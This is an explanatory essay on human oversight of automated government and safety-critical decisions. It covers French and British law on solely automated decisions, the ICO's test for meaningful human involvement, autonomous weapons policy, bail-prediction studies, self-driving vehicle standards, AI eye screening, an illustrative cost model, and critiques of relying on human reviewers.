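France lets a public agency fully automate a decision only if the agency can explain the system. In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the Constitutional Council upheld a law that let agencies base more individual decisions solely on algorithms, because the law included safeguards. An agency must disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. Anyone affected can appeal to the agency, which must then decide without relying solely on the algorithm. An agency may not use sensitive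 data, such as health records, in a fully automated decision.

The Council added that an agency must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. It concluded that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis for a decision if it can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation. This still seems to allow machine learning if the agency trains and tests a model, then fixes its rules before use. The agency would still have to explain the result in each case, which is easy for a short scoring formula and very hard for a large neural network, even a fixed one.

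### Britain's change of course

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Significant decisions made solely by machine used to be unlawful unless an exception applied, but most are now lawful if the organisation provides safeguards.

| Type of decision | British rule since February 2026 |
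|---|---|
| Significant decision without sensitive data | Full automation allowed, with four safeguards |
| Significant decision using sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity | Full automation only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law provides for it and there is a substantial public interest; the safeguards also apply |
| Significant decision relying on a "recognised legitimate interest", a list of pre-approved purposes | No full automation |
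| Police decision with a significant adverse effect | Full automation allowed, with limits on sensitive data; police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable |

The four safeguards are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request, and a way to contest the result. A person therefore becomes involved mostly after the decision, and only if someone asks. That could be weeks too late for the tenant whose rent money has stopped. Many benefit claims also include health records, so agencies will often need to meet the stricter conditions for sensitive data, though a law that authorises the automation can satisfy one of those conditions.

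*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Samiul Huq, 2026; not Aziz Huq) points out that the safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influences the result. An agency that adds a proper reviewer therefore no longer has to provide the four safeguards, although courts can still review the decision under ordinary public law. While the Act was still a bill, Mariano delli Santi's *Briefing* (2025) for the Open Rights Group urged Parliament to extend the old Article 22 rights to partly automated decisions. That would have removed the incentive to argue about how much an official contributed.

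In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

### The test for meaningful human involvement

Much now depends on what "meaningful" means. Under Article 22A, anyone assessing a decision must consider how far it relies on profiling, but the Act has no fuller definition. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives one in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should:

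- review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision

All this has to happen in every case, before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as meaningful involvement. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager is meaningfully involved because they review the data before deciding to issue a warning. Human involvement is not meaningful when a bank's system sets credit limits from customers' profiles and a person looks only if the customer complains.

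Spot checks also do not count as human involvement in the cases nobody reviews. An agency that sends only its riskiest quarter of decisions to reviewers might meet a numerical limit on harm, but the ICO would treat the other three quarters as fully automated. In Britain this triggers the safeguards but does not by itself make the decisions unlawful, so the agency can keep its targeted reviews. In the EU, however, it would need an exception under Article 22.

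The ICO's test, like Canada's directive and Article 14 of the EU AI Act, sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It is mainly useful for identifying reviews that could not work, such as those by clerks who cannot see the evidence or are not allowed to disagree. Such reviews may be fairly common, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

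The test could also change. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), and the ICO must also write a code of practice that courts will have to take into account. Under Article 22D, ministers can, with Parliament's approval, define by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement in particular cases.

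### Weapons and nuclear launch

The decision to kill someone is the clearest candidate for reserving to humans, but US policy does not do so. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires the department to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

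The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop for each strike. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop incoming missiles, so an officer might switch on an automatic defence and watch it work. A commander could also exercise judgment earlier, by choosing where a weapon may operate, for how long and against which kinds of target. This flexibility makes sense against missiles, but it is harder to justify if the targets are people and a family has walked into the area in the hours since the commander approved the attack.

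Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, whether the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy, and whether it can stop or seek an operator's input if it cannot complete an attack as the commander intended. Some systems are exempt from this review, including certain supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it for urgent military need. The process is more like approving a risky product than reserving a decision for people, because a weapon that performs well enough can pass.

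Decisions to use nuclear weapons come closer to being truly reserved for people. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower because it does not mention the information that reaches the leader, and it is a political commitment with no means of verification.

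The omission matters because a leader may have only minutes to respond to a warning. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. If AI filtered the data, assessed the threat and ranked the options, a president could keep formal control but have little basis for disagreeing with the AI. The case for human control does not depend on people making these decisions better than machines. Nobody has enough data on nuclear launch decisions to measure either one's error rate, and a single mistake could kill millions.

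### Aziz Huq's alternative

There is plenty of data for most routine government decisions, and Aziz Huq argues that in such cases people would often be better served by a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". By this he means that the tool must not rely on flawed data, must meet common industry standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. He admits that someone still has to work out what those last conditions require. His meaning is broader than the statistical one, in which a tool is well calibrated if the events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

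Huq first argues that machine learning often makes fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. He cites a study of domestic violence defendants which estimated that letting a machine decide whom to release before trial could cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%. Other researchers doubt that anyone can predict violence by individuals at all. Huq also describes how Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents and went back to human judgment, which found far fewer. Reserving that decision for people presumably harmed households with bad pipes.

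He then questions whether human decisions treat people with more respect. A claimant may have to describe her private life to a powerful stranger who dislikes her and gives her case a few minutes. The legal process can be as baffling to her as an algorithm. Some people might find a machine less humiliating. Users of a therapy chatbot, for example, said they didn't feel judged.

Huq doubts that scattered individuals with a right to a human decision could do much to restrain a government from abusing its power. He prefers more direct measures, such as limits on the concentration of power, and would use frequent audits to counter automation bias. He accepts that a human role could be worth keeping in lethal drone strikes if it reduced their number without seriously harming a war effort.

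Huq would keep machines out of decisions where nobody can measure what they are supposed to predict, such as a teacher's contribution, and out of ethical judgments. By excluding ethical judgments, he concedes much of the argument from discretion. In practice, his approach and Germany's section 35a might lead to different results in only a few cases.

The replies differ over what should replace or accompany a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* discusses Huq's view that people should insist on better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them, and suggests that the public may eventually demand AI decisions. Solove and Matsumi object that flaws in human judgment do not show that a machine would do better, because comparing the two leaves out much of what deciding about people involves.

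Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for whole systems. This addresses a weakness in Huq's proposal, because a system can be very accurate on average but wrong about one tenant, who cannot tell from her own case whether it is well calibrated. Jeremias Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right in Article 22 has failed both to ensure accuracy and to protect dignity. He wants the law to support human agency by other means, because humans in the loop can't secure that agency alone.

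Huq has the better argument for high-volume decisions that depend on facts, provided those affected can easily get a person to review the decision. His argument is much weaker when the facts do not settle what the agency should do, as in deciding whether to evict the tenant who hid her income.

### When the official nearly always agrees

All these rules become hard to apply when a person formally makes the decision but in practice follows the system's output. Courts have looked at how much the decision depends on that output. In the SCHUFA case, the score counted as a decision because it played a "determining role". In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, but not as "the determinative factor" in whether an offender could be safely supervised in the community. Neither test sets a numerical threshold, and a judge who follows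 the score every time can say that other factors supported the same conclusion.

A high rate of agreement can be a sign that officials are approving a system's recommendations without checking them properly, but it doesn't prove that they are. Suppose officials accept 99.5% of recommendations. They may be catching every error if the system is wrong in 0.5% of cases, but they are missing at least nine errors in ten if it is wrong in 5%. An agency therefore has to know the system's error rate before it can tell how carefully its officials are checking.

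The working conditions are easier for an outsider to check. Nevada's employment department planned to have AI read hearing transcripts and evidence in disputes over unemployment benefits and then recommend a ruling, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). A human referee would review each recommendation and sign or revise it. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A person typically reads about 1,250 words in five minutes, and the transcript of a half-hour hearing runs to roughly 4,500. A referee who had conducted the hearing might still check the recommendation properly in that time, but one who had not would have to trust the system's account of the evidence and would probably fail the ICO's test if it applied in Nevada.

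The plan also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. A referee who agrees only has to sign, but one who disagrees has to rewrite the ruling, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. These investigations could reveal faults in the system, but referees with a long queue would have a reason to sign rulings they doubted, unless the department gave them extra time for the ones they changed.

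## Allowing automation that does better than officials at lower cost

The three hours that Nevada wanted to cut from each ruling also lengthen the wait for the worker at the end of the queue, who has no benefits while the dispute lasts. Supporters of automation start from delays like this and compare a system with the officials it would assist or replace. They don't favor a decision because a human made it, and they can accept a system that makes mistakes if it does better than the officials.

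### Officials as the baseline

The American legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that government already runs on algorithms, both in officials' heads and in its own procedures. They say people are also complex, inscrutable and biased, the faults that critics find in machine learning. Officials forget things, get tired and may be prejudiced without knowing it, and groups of officials talk each other into bad ideas. In Coglianese and Lai's view, the choice should depend on which kind of algorithm will work better, so a machine does not have to be perfect to be preferred.

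They also count delay as a failure. In The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), they cite the US Internal Revenue Service, which estimated in early 2022 that as many as 35 million tax returns from 2021 were still unprocessed. It planned to hire up to 10,000 people to process them. An error rate doesn't capture this harm, because a refund correctly approved a year late is still a correct decision.

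Inconsistency is harder to see than delay. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, uses "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgements that should agree. It cites a study of US asylum cases, assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. At least one of them must have been deciding many cases wrongly, but nobody could have discovered this by reading a single file. A later paper by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan adds that the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. Sunstein has since argued that algorithms can avoid such noise, according to Conversable Economist's *The benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (2025), which says people can be swayed by the weather or by whether it is before or after lunch.

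A fixed scoring formula gives the same answer to the same file every time, but it can be consistently wrong. A system built on a language model may not even be consistent, since it can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Kahneman and his co-authors spend much of their book on ways to make human judgement more consistent, such as having people assess a case independently before they discuss it. An agency whose officials decide similar cases differently could try that before replacing them.

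Coglianese and Lai say that an agency must be able to state its goal precisely, have relevant and current data, and check that the system improves on the status quo. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, they also advise administrators to plan for public and legal controversy. The requirement for a precise goal would exclude discretionary decisions, such as whether to evict the tenant who hid her income. Solove and Matsumi go further in objecting to comparing automated systems with officials, a line of reasoning they call the "Awful Human Argument".

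### The New York bail study

For years, the best-known evidence comparing automation with officials came from bail hearings. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there decided whom to release before trial, and the law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from information such as the charge and the defendant's criminal record.

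They then had to deal with missing data, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others, so the researchers used these differences between judges. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and had the model choose which of them to jail until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. They then compared the model's choices with the stricter judges' choices.

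In one simulation, the model cut offending, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. It could instead jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in offending. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. The researchers also found that the model could make these gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

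These effects are large, but no court had let the model make its decisions. A tool's effect depends on how judges use it, and McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that adding a recommendation to a risk prediction changed judges' bail decisions even when the prediction stayed the same. The outcome measure is also narrow. If a judge releases a mother because she has a baby at home and she then misses a hearing, the release looks like a mistake, even though she may have missed the hearing only because she could not find childcare. The study also compared one model with one city's judges more than a decade ago. It shows how to make the comparison, but another agency would have to repeat it with its own officials.

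### When a human check makes things worse

The bail study compared a machine with people working alone, whereas *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined a large mid-Atlantic city where judges already saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. It compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have produced at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look bad merely for being lenient.

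About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random ones. In this city, then, requiring that a person make the final decision increased the harm the requirement was supposed to prevent.

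The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, apparently by using information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances than the weaker judges, who put more on demographic factors such as race. An agency could track how each reviewer's overrides turn out and let only those who improve on the system override it. This is easier for bail than for benefits, because a court can see whether a released defendant returns, while an agency has to reinvestigate a refused claim to learn whether it was genuine.

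### Britain's careful and competent driver

British law sets the safety standard for self-driving vehicles by comparison with human drivers. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows a minister to authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally while nobody controls it or watches the road ready to step in. The vehicle therefore cannot rely on a human on the loop to prevent a crash. The minister judges safety against a statement of principles, which must aim for the vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for British roads to be safer than they would be without the vehicles.

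The standard of a careful and competent driver is stricter than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had also consulted on requiring vehicles to be safer overall than the average driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident. The draft statement in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) adopts the careful and competent standard. The department thinks a higher standard would delay vehicles that could save lives, and says nobody has defined one that a regulator could measure.

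"Careful and competent" is not easy to measure either. The department considered a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it. Trials in Britain are too small to produce statistically significant results, police collision records are incomplete, and collisions on the road happen too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle. If careful drivers had, hypothetically, one serious crash every 10 million miles, a developer would need about 30 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles were no worse. The trade body techUK also doubts that a direct comparison would be meaningful, because the data on human driving do not match the roads and conditions for which a vehicle is designed.

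The department would test how a vehicle behaves. Its ten draft principles cover areas such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather. Officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar benchmark, a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) describes the checks for pilots without a safety driver. Assessors audit the company's safety processes, then examine its safety case, a structured argument, backed by test results, that the vehicle meets the requirements. They then run their own spot checks in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Once the vehicles are in service, the company must give notice of the most urgent safety incidents within 24 hours.

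This approach assumes that a vehicle that behaves like a careful driver will also crash as rarely as one. That assumption is reasonable for people, but a machine could pass every test and then fail in a way no human would, and the department expects self-driving vehicles to bring some different risks. The minister must publish a yearly assessment of how the whole fleet performs, which checks the assumption once the vehicles are in use. The minister can also suspend or withdraw an authorisation, even over a single traffic infraction.

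American results so far suggest that self-driving vehicles can meet the standard. The department cites research by the driverless taxi company Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 with nobody at the wheel. Waymo found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. Careful drivers would have to be more than six times safer than that human benchmark to do better than Waymo's vehicles. However, the 85% figure comes from one company in a few American cities. Under one of the draft principles, the minister should also look for any disproportionate increase in risk to a particular group, such as cyclists.

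The main authorisation scheme is not yet in force. The department expects the rest of the Act to take effect in late 2027, and the statement goes before Parliament that year, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). The same benchmark has spread abroad. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum, with support from China, the EU, Japan and the United States, adopted rules in June requiring automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

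### Approving a diagnosis without a clinician

In medicine, a regulator can measure a system's accuracy before anyone relies on it. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. It was the first device allowed to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*.

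The FDA kept the permission narrow. Its *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* (2018) limits the software to checking for more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. "De Novo" is the route for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. From a usable photograph, the software can give only a positive result, which sends the patient to an eye specialist, or a negative one, which means the patient should come back in 12 months.

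The company tested the software on more than 900 adults. The software detected 87.3% of those who had the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 89.5% of those who did not (its specificity), the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) reported. The trial measured these rates against a gold-standard diagnosis, and both exceeded targets the researchers had set in advance, according to the University of Iowa (2018). Those targets, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, were in effect the acceptance criterion.

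The trial did not compare the software with ordinary eye doctors. The comparison with people was instead about what would happen without the software. CLP's *FDA clears AI-based device to detect diabetes-related eye problems* quotes an FDA director, Malvina Eydelman, as saying that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year.

Suppose 100 people in a town have the disease, and its eye doctors detect 95% of the cases they see but see only half of the patients, so they find about 48 cases. The software would find about 87 if it were used on all 100 at their family doctor's surgery. But if it replaced the eye doctors for the half who already go, it would find about 44 of those 50 cases instead of 48. The same software can be better or worse than people depending on who, if anyone, would otherwise do the work.

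The arrangement also puts people where they are most useful. A specialist examines every positive result, so a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary appointment for the patient. Nobody reviews the negatives, and about 13% of people who have the disease get a false all-clear that stands until the next screening. A benefits agency could do the same by letting software approve claims alone and sending every proposed refusal to an official. Wrong approvals would go unreviewed, as false all-clears do here.

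Later systems have improved on these figures. In 2024, the FDA cleared AEYE Health's software for use with a handheld camera. The software has a sensitivity of 92% to 93% and a specificity of 89% to 94%, according to company figures in Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening*.

### A cost comparison per claim

An agency can make a similar comparison for its own claims and include costs. H is the cost of one wrong decision, including the harm to the claimant and the agency's expense in correcting it. All the figures below are invented.

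| Arrangement | Cost per claim | If H is £100 | If H is £650 | If H is £1,200 | If H is £5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | £40 + 0.04H | £44 | £66 | £88 | £240 |
| AI with full review | £15 + 0.03H | £18 | £34.50 | £51 | £165 |
| AI alone | £2 + 0.05H | £7 | £34.50 | £62 | £252 |

Officials alone cost £40 a claim and get 4% of claims wrong. AI with full review is cheaper and more accurate, so it is the better choice whatever H is. The harder choice is between full review and AI alone. Review adds £13 to the cost of each claim and prevents two wrong decisions in every 100 claims, which works out at £650 per error prevented. AI alone is therefore better only when H is below £650. At £1,200, the cost of a wrongful suspension in the housing example, full review saves £11 a claim compared with AI alone, or £1.1 million a year on 100,000 claims.

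AI alone also beats officials alone until H reaches £3,800, even though it makes more mistakes. It would fail at any value of H if a system had to be at least as accurate as the people it replaces, as British law requires of vehicles. But it would pass for most everyday decisions if the agency could accept lower accuracy to save money. Supporters of automation usually argue that machines are accurate, which does not justify accepting lower accuracy to save money.

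The break-even point depends heavily on how many errors the reviewers correct. Those in the example correct 40% of the AI's errors, after subtracting any they add. If they corrected 80%, each prevented error would cost £325, and if they corrected 10%, it would cost £2,600. If they made decisions worse, as most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did, full review would not be worthwhile at any value of H.

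Reviewing only some claims can be better than either choice. Suppose a quarter of claims contain 80% of the AI's errors, and the agency can identify that quarter. Reviewing only those claims brings the cost to £5.25 + 0.034H per claim. When H is £1,200, that is about £46, which is less than any arrangement in the table. It is also the cheapest option for any other H between about £200 and £2,400.

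### What the sum leaves out

The error rates in the table are averages, so they do not show how much harm a single faulty update could do. If an update misread irregular earnings and wrongly refused 8,000 claimants, the harm at £1,200 each would be £9.6 million. At that value of H, AI alone would save £2.6 million a year compared with officials, so one such update would cancel almost four years of gains. Each error may also do more harm when thousands arrive together, because 8,000 appeals would overwhelm an office that normally handles a few hundred.

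H also varies between people. If nine claimants in ten would lose £100 from a wrong decision and the tenth would lose £5,000, the average loss is £590 and AI alone is the better choice on average. But reviewing a claim with £5,000 at stake is worth £87. If the agency can identify those claims without asking everyone intrusive questions, it could review them and let the AI decide the rest.

A finance department might leave out the harm to claimants and count only what the agency spends to correct a wrong decision, say £50. With H at £50, AI alone looks best for every claimant, including those who would be evicted because of a wrong decision. How the agency sets H therefore matters at least as much as how accurately it measures the error rates.

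Distrust of automated decisions also costs an agency money, whether or not the distrust is reasonable. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes how people may prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally outperform them. If automated decisions led an extra 5% of claimants to appeal, at £300 an appeal, the cost would average £15 a claim, more than the agency saves by dropping review.

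*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a paper from the research lab of the bank Santander, lists four losses that appear only years later and that ordinary cost estimates miss: experienced staff's unwritten knowledge, the ability to recover when systems fail together, the expense of bringing people back if the law later requires them, and trust. Under the paper's method, automating a role must first bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The role is then scored from 0 to 1 on each of the four risks, and a person stays involved if any score is 0.70 or more. In one example, approving loans in Britain scores about 0.85 for regulatory risk, so the AI does the work and a person supervises.

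The scores are less precise than they look, because the weights behind them come from discussions within the lab. But the point about lost knowledge still applies to government. An agency whose officials have not assessed a claim for five years cannot easily switch off a faulty system, because nobody is left who can do the work by hand.

### Savings forecasts and scarce reviewers

Official forecasts of savings are usually much cruder than this. In January 2025, the British government's *State of Digital Government Review* put the unrealised savings and productivity gains from fully digitising public services at more than £45 billion a year. This estimate covers the whole public sector, and AI accounts for only part of it, so it cannot show whether automating any particular decision is worthwhile.

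Other estimates begin with staff time. Gray Barrett, an official at the US State Department, estimates that its chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week on average, Will reports. For every 1,000 users on a 40-hour week, that equals 50 full-time jobs. Turning those hours into money requires more assumptions. The department's budget falls only if it employs fewer people, and the public gains only if staff use the time well. Estimates of time saved on drafting also don't measure whether the resulting decisions were right, which is the other half of the comparison.

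Staff shortages can push agencies towards automation even without a forecast. Rudolf Rojas of the US Department of Agriculture gave this kind of reason on 21 October 2026, when he called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". He was talking about AI agents on the department's networks, not decisions about benefits. He also called for national rules on AI, citing railways and nuclear energy as industries the country had regulated well.

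A shortage like the one Rojas described would still change the calculation for a benefits office. If it doubled the cost of review from £13 to £26 a claim, the break-even point would rise from £650 to £1,300. With H at £1,200, AI alone would then cost £62 a claim and full review £64, so the agency would have a financial case for dropping its reviewers even though the system was no more accurate than before. Rojas attributed his department's shortage to cutbacks, so a government can create this financial case by cutting its own budget.

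## Holding the agency responsible instead of the individual reviewer

When a government cuts its budget, it may keep its reviewers but give each of them more cases. A human still reviews every decision, but the reviewers catch fewer errors and remain responsible for those they miss. Some scholars therefore want lawmakers to stop treating the reviewer as the main safeguard and to make the agency prove that the whole arrangement works.

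### The case against requiring a reviewer

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by University of Michigan professor Ben Green, gives the fullest version of this argument. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found three types of requirement. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others stress that officials may depart from the system's output. The most demanding require human input to be "meaningful".

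Green objects that all of these policies depend on people overseeing algorithms effectively, when the experimental evidence suggests they can't. He argues that this makes the policies harmful as well as useless. If a system is inaccurate or unfair, critics can press the agency to fix it or stop using it. Once the agency adds a reviewer, it can answer that a person checks every case, so the faulty system gains legitimacy without getting better.

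One of his examples is the Loomis sentencing case, in which the court allowed risk scores partly because judges were free to disregard them. In another, Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, in 2020 after a false facial recognition match. The police chief later blamed sloppy detective work. The criticism had merit, but it also made it easier to keep using the software.

The strongest reason to hold the agency responsible is that it controls most of what determines the share of errors reviewers catch. Managers choose the system, set reviewers' targets and decide which records reviewers can open. A reviewer allotted five minutes per case cannot decide to take thirty. If she takes the blame for missed errors, the people who could prevent them have little reason to act. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green making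 a similar point about the people who oversee Google's decisions to ban Gmail accounts, who have many cases and a tight schedule.

### Blame and the nearest operator

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern of blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology.

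Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators shut off the remaining pumps because their instruments wrongly suggested too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the level in the steam generator tank, and managers had put up with faulty filters for weeks. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error.

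Elish sees the same pattern in the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever that software was driving. Days later the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bears some of the blame, since she may have been watching a video, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that seldom required her to step in.

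Operators do not always get the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation had found a software error. Mistakes in benefit payments also tend to emerge slowly, so the public may well blame the agency or its supplier, although the reviewer who signed the letter is still the easiest person for the agency to discipline.

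*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a worse case from the US Navy. In 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which station was steering because the on-screen notice was too small for the helmsmen to spot. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

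### What the human is there to do

Crootof and colleagues criticize lawmakers for adding a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses without saying what the person should do. They take no side on whether machines should make any particular decision. They list nine possible roles for the person, which can overlap. The examples in the table apply these roles to the invented housing agency.

| Role | Purpose | Example in the housing agency |
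|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or results that do not suit the case | Releases money that the system was wrong to stop |
| Resilience | Take over or shut down in an emergency | Switches the system off after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Explains to a tenant why her payment stopped |
| Dignitary | Respect the person affected | Listens to the tenant before deciding |
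| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | Signs the decision and answers for it |
| Stand-in | Show that something has been done, or represent human values | Lets the minister tell Parliament that a person is involved |
| Friction | Slow the process | Can stop only as many payments a day as she can read |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a job | Keeps a post that software could replace |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | Helps tenants use the online form |

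A catch rate measures only the corrective role, not whether an official gives tenants a real hearing. The roles can also conflict, since a manager who wants faster decisions will see friction as a fault. If lawmakers require "human oversight" without choosing among these roles, nobody can test whether the requirement works.

The list also shows the limits of Green's argument. Evidence that people are poor at finding a system's errors is a strong reason not to rely on them for that, but it has little bearing on whether a tenant should be able to explain herself to a person before she loses her home.

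Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the person and the machine as one system, as regulators already do to some extent for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Regulators would consider screen design, training, workload and management as well as the software.

### A benefits system in Green's two stages

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm in a decision before it can do so, and to give empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposes. The agency would then have to submit this justification to democratic public review and obtain approval before using the algorithm.

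Suppose the housing agency had to do this for a system that would flag 3,000 claims a year, half of them wrongly. Under Green's approach, the justification depends on how much discretion the decision calls for and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The agency could not easily defend stopping payments automatically, because the system is often wrong and officials are supposed to consider hardship. So it would propose using the flags only to select claims for officials to examine.

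Next, the agency has to show that its officials can catch about 74% of the wrong flags, the rate needed to keep wrongful suspensions to 392 a year. It tests them on 400 old flags that investigators have since resolved, half of which were wrong, and allows ten minutes per case, as it plans to do in practice. The officials catch 128 of the 200 wrong flags, or 64%. At that rate, 540 tenants a year would wrongly lose their money, so the proposal fails.

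The agency then gives officials access to employers' pay records and half an hour per case, and repeats the test with new cases. This time they catch 164 of 200 wrong flags, or 82%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between 77% and 87%, so the proposal passes. About 270 wrongful suspensions a year would remain. The officials also dismiss 20 of the 200 correct flags, which would mean missing about 150 more bad claims a year. The longer checks take 1,500 hours a year instead of 500.

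The agency publishes these results and takes them to a legislative committee. A tenants' group points out that only nine of the test cases involved disabled claimants, far too few to show how the system treats them. The committee approves the system for one year and orders a larger audit of cases involving disabled claimants. If the law had required only human review, the agency could have started with ten-minute checks, and nobody would have known that officials were missing more than a third of the wrong flags.

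### Audit committees and public registers

Governments already do some of this, but approval usually doesn't depend on it. *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, suggests questions for the audit and risk committees of public bodies. These include whether the organisation has documented its risk appetite, who is accountable for AI embedded in a supplier's product, and how managers will use evidence to stop, redesign or expand a pilot. The guide warns that pilots can drift into live use without proper controls.

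The National Audit Office lists human oversight as one of five example safeguards, alongside bias testing and clear accountability for outcomes. Treating oversight as one safeguard among several is about right. But none of its suggested questions is about how many errors reviewers catch. The closest is whether the organisation is managing the risk of overreliance on automation, which an agency could answer by describing a training course.

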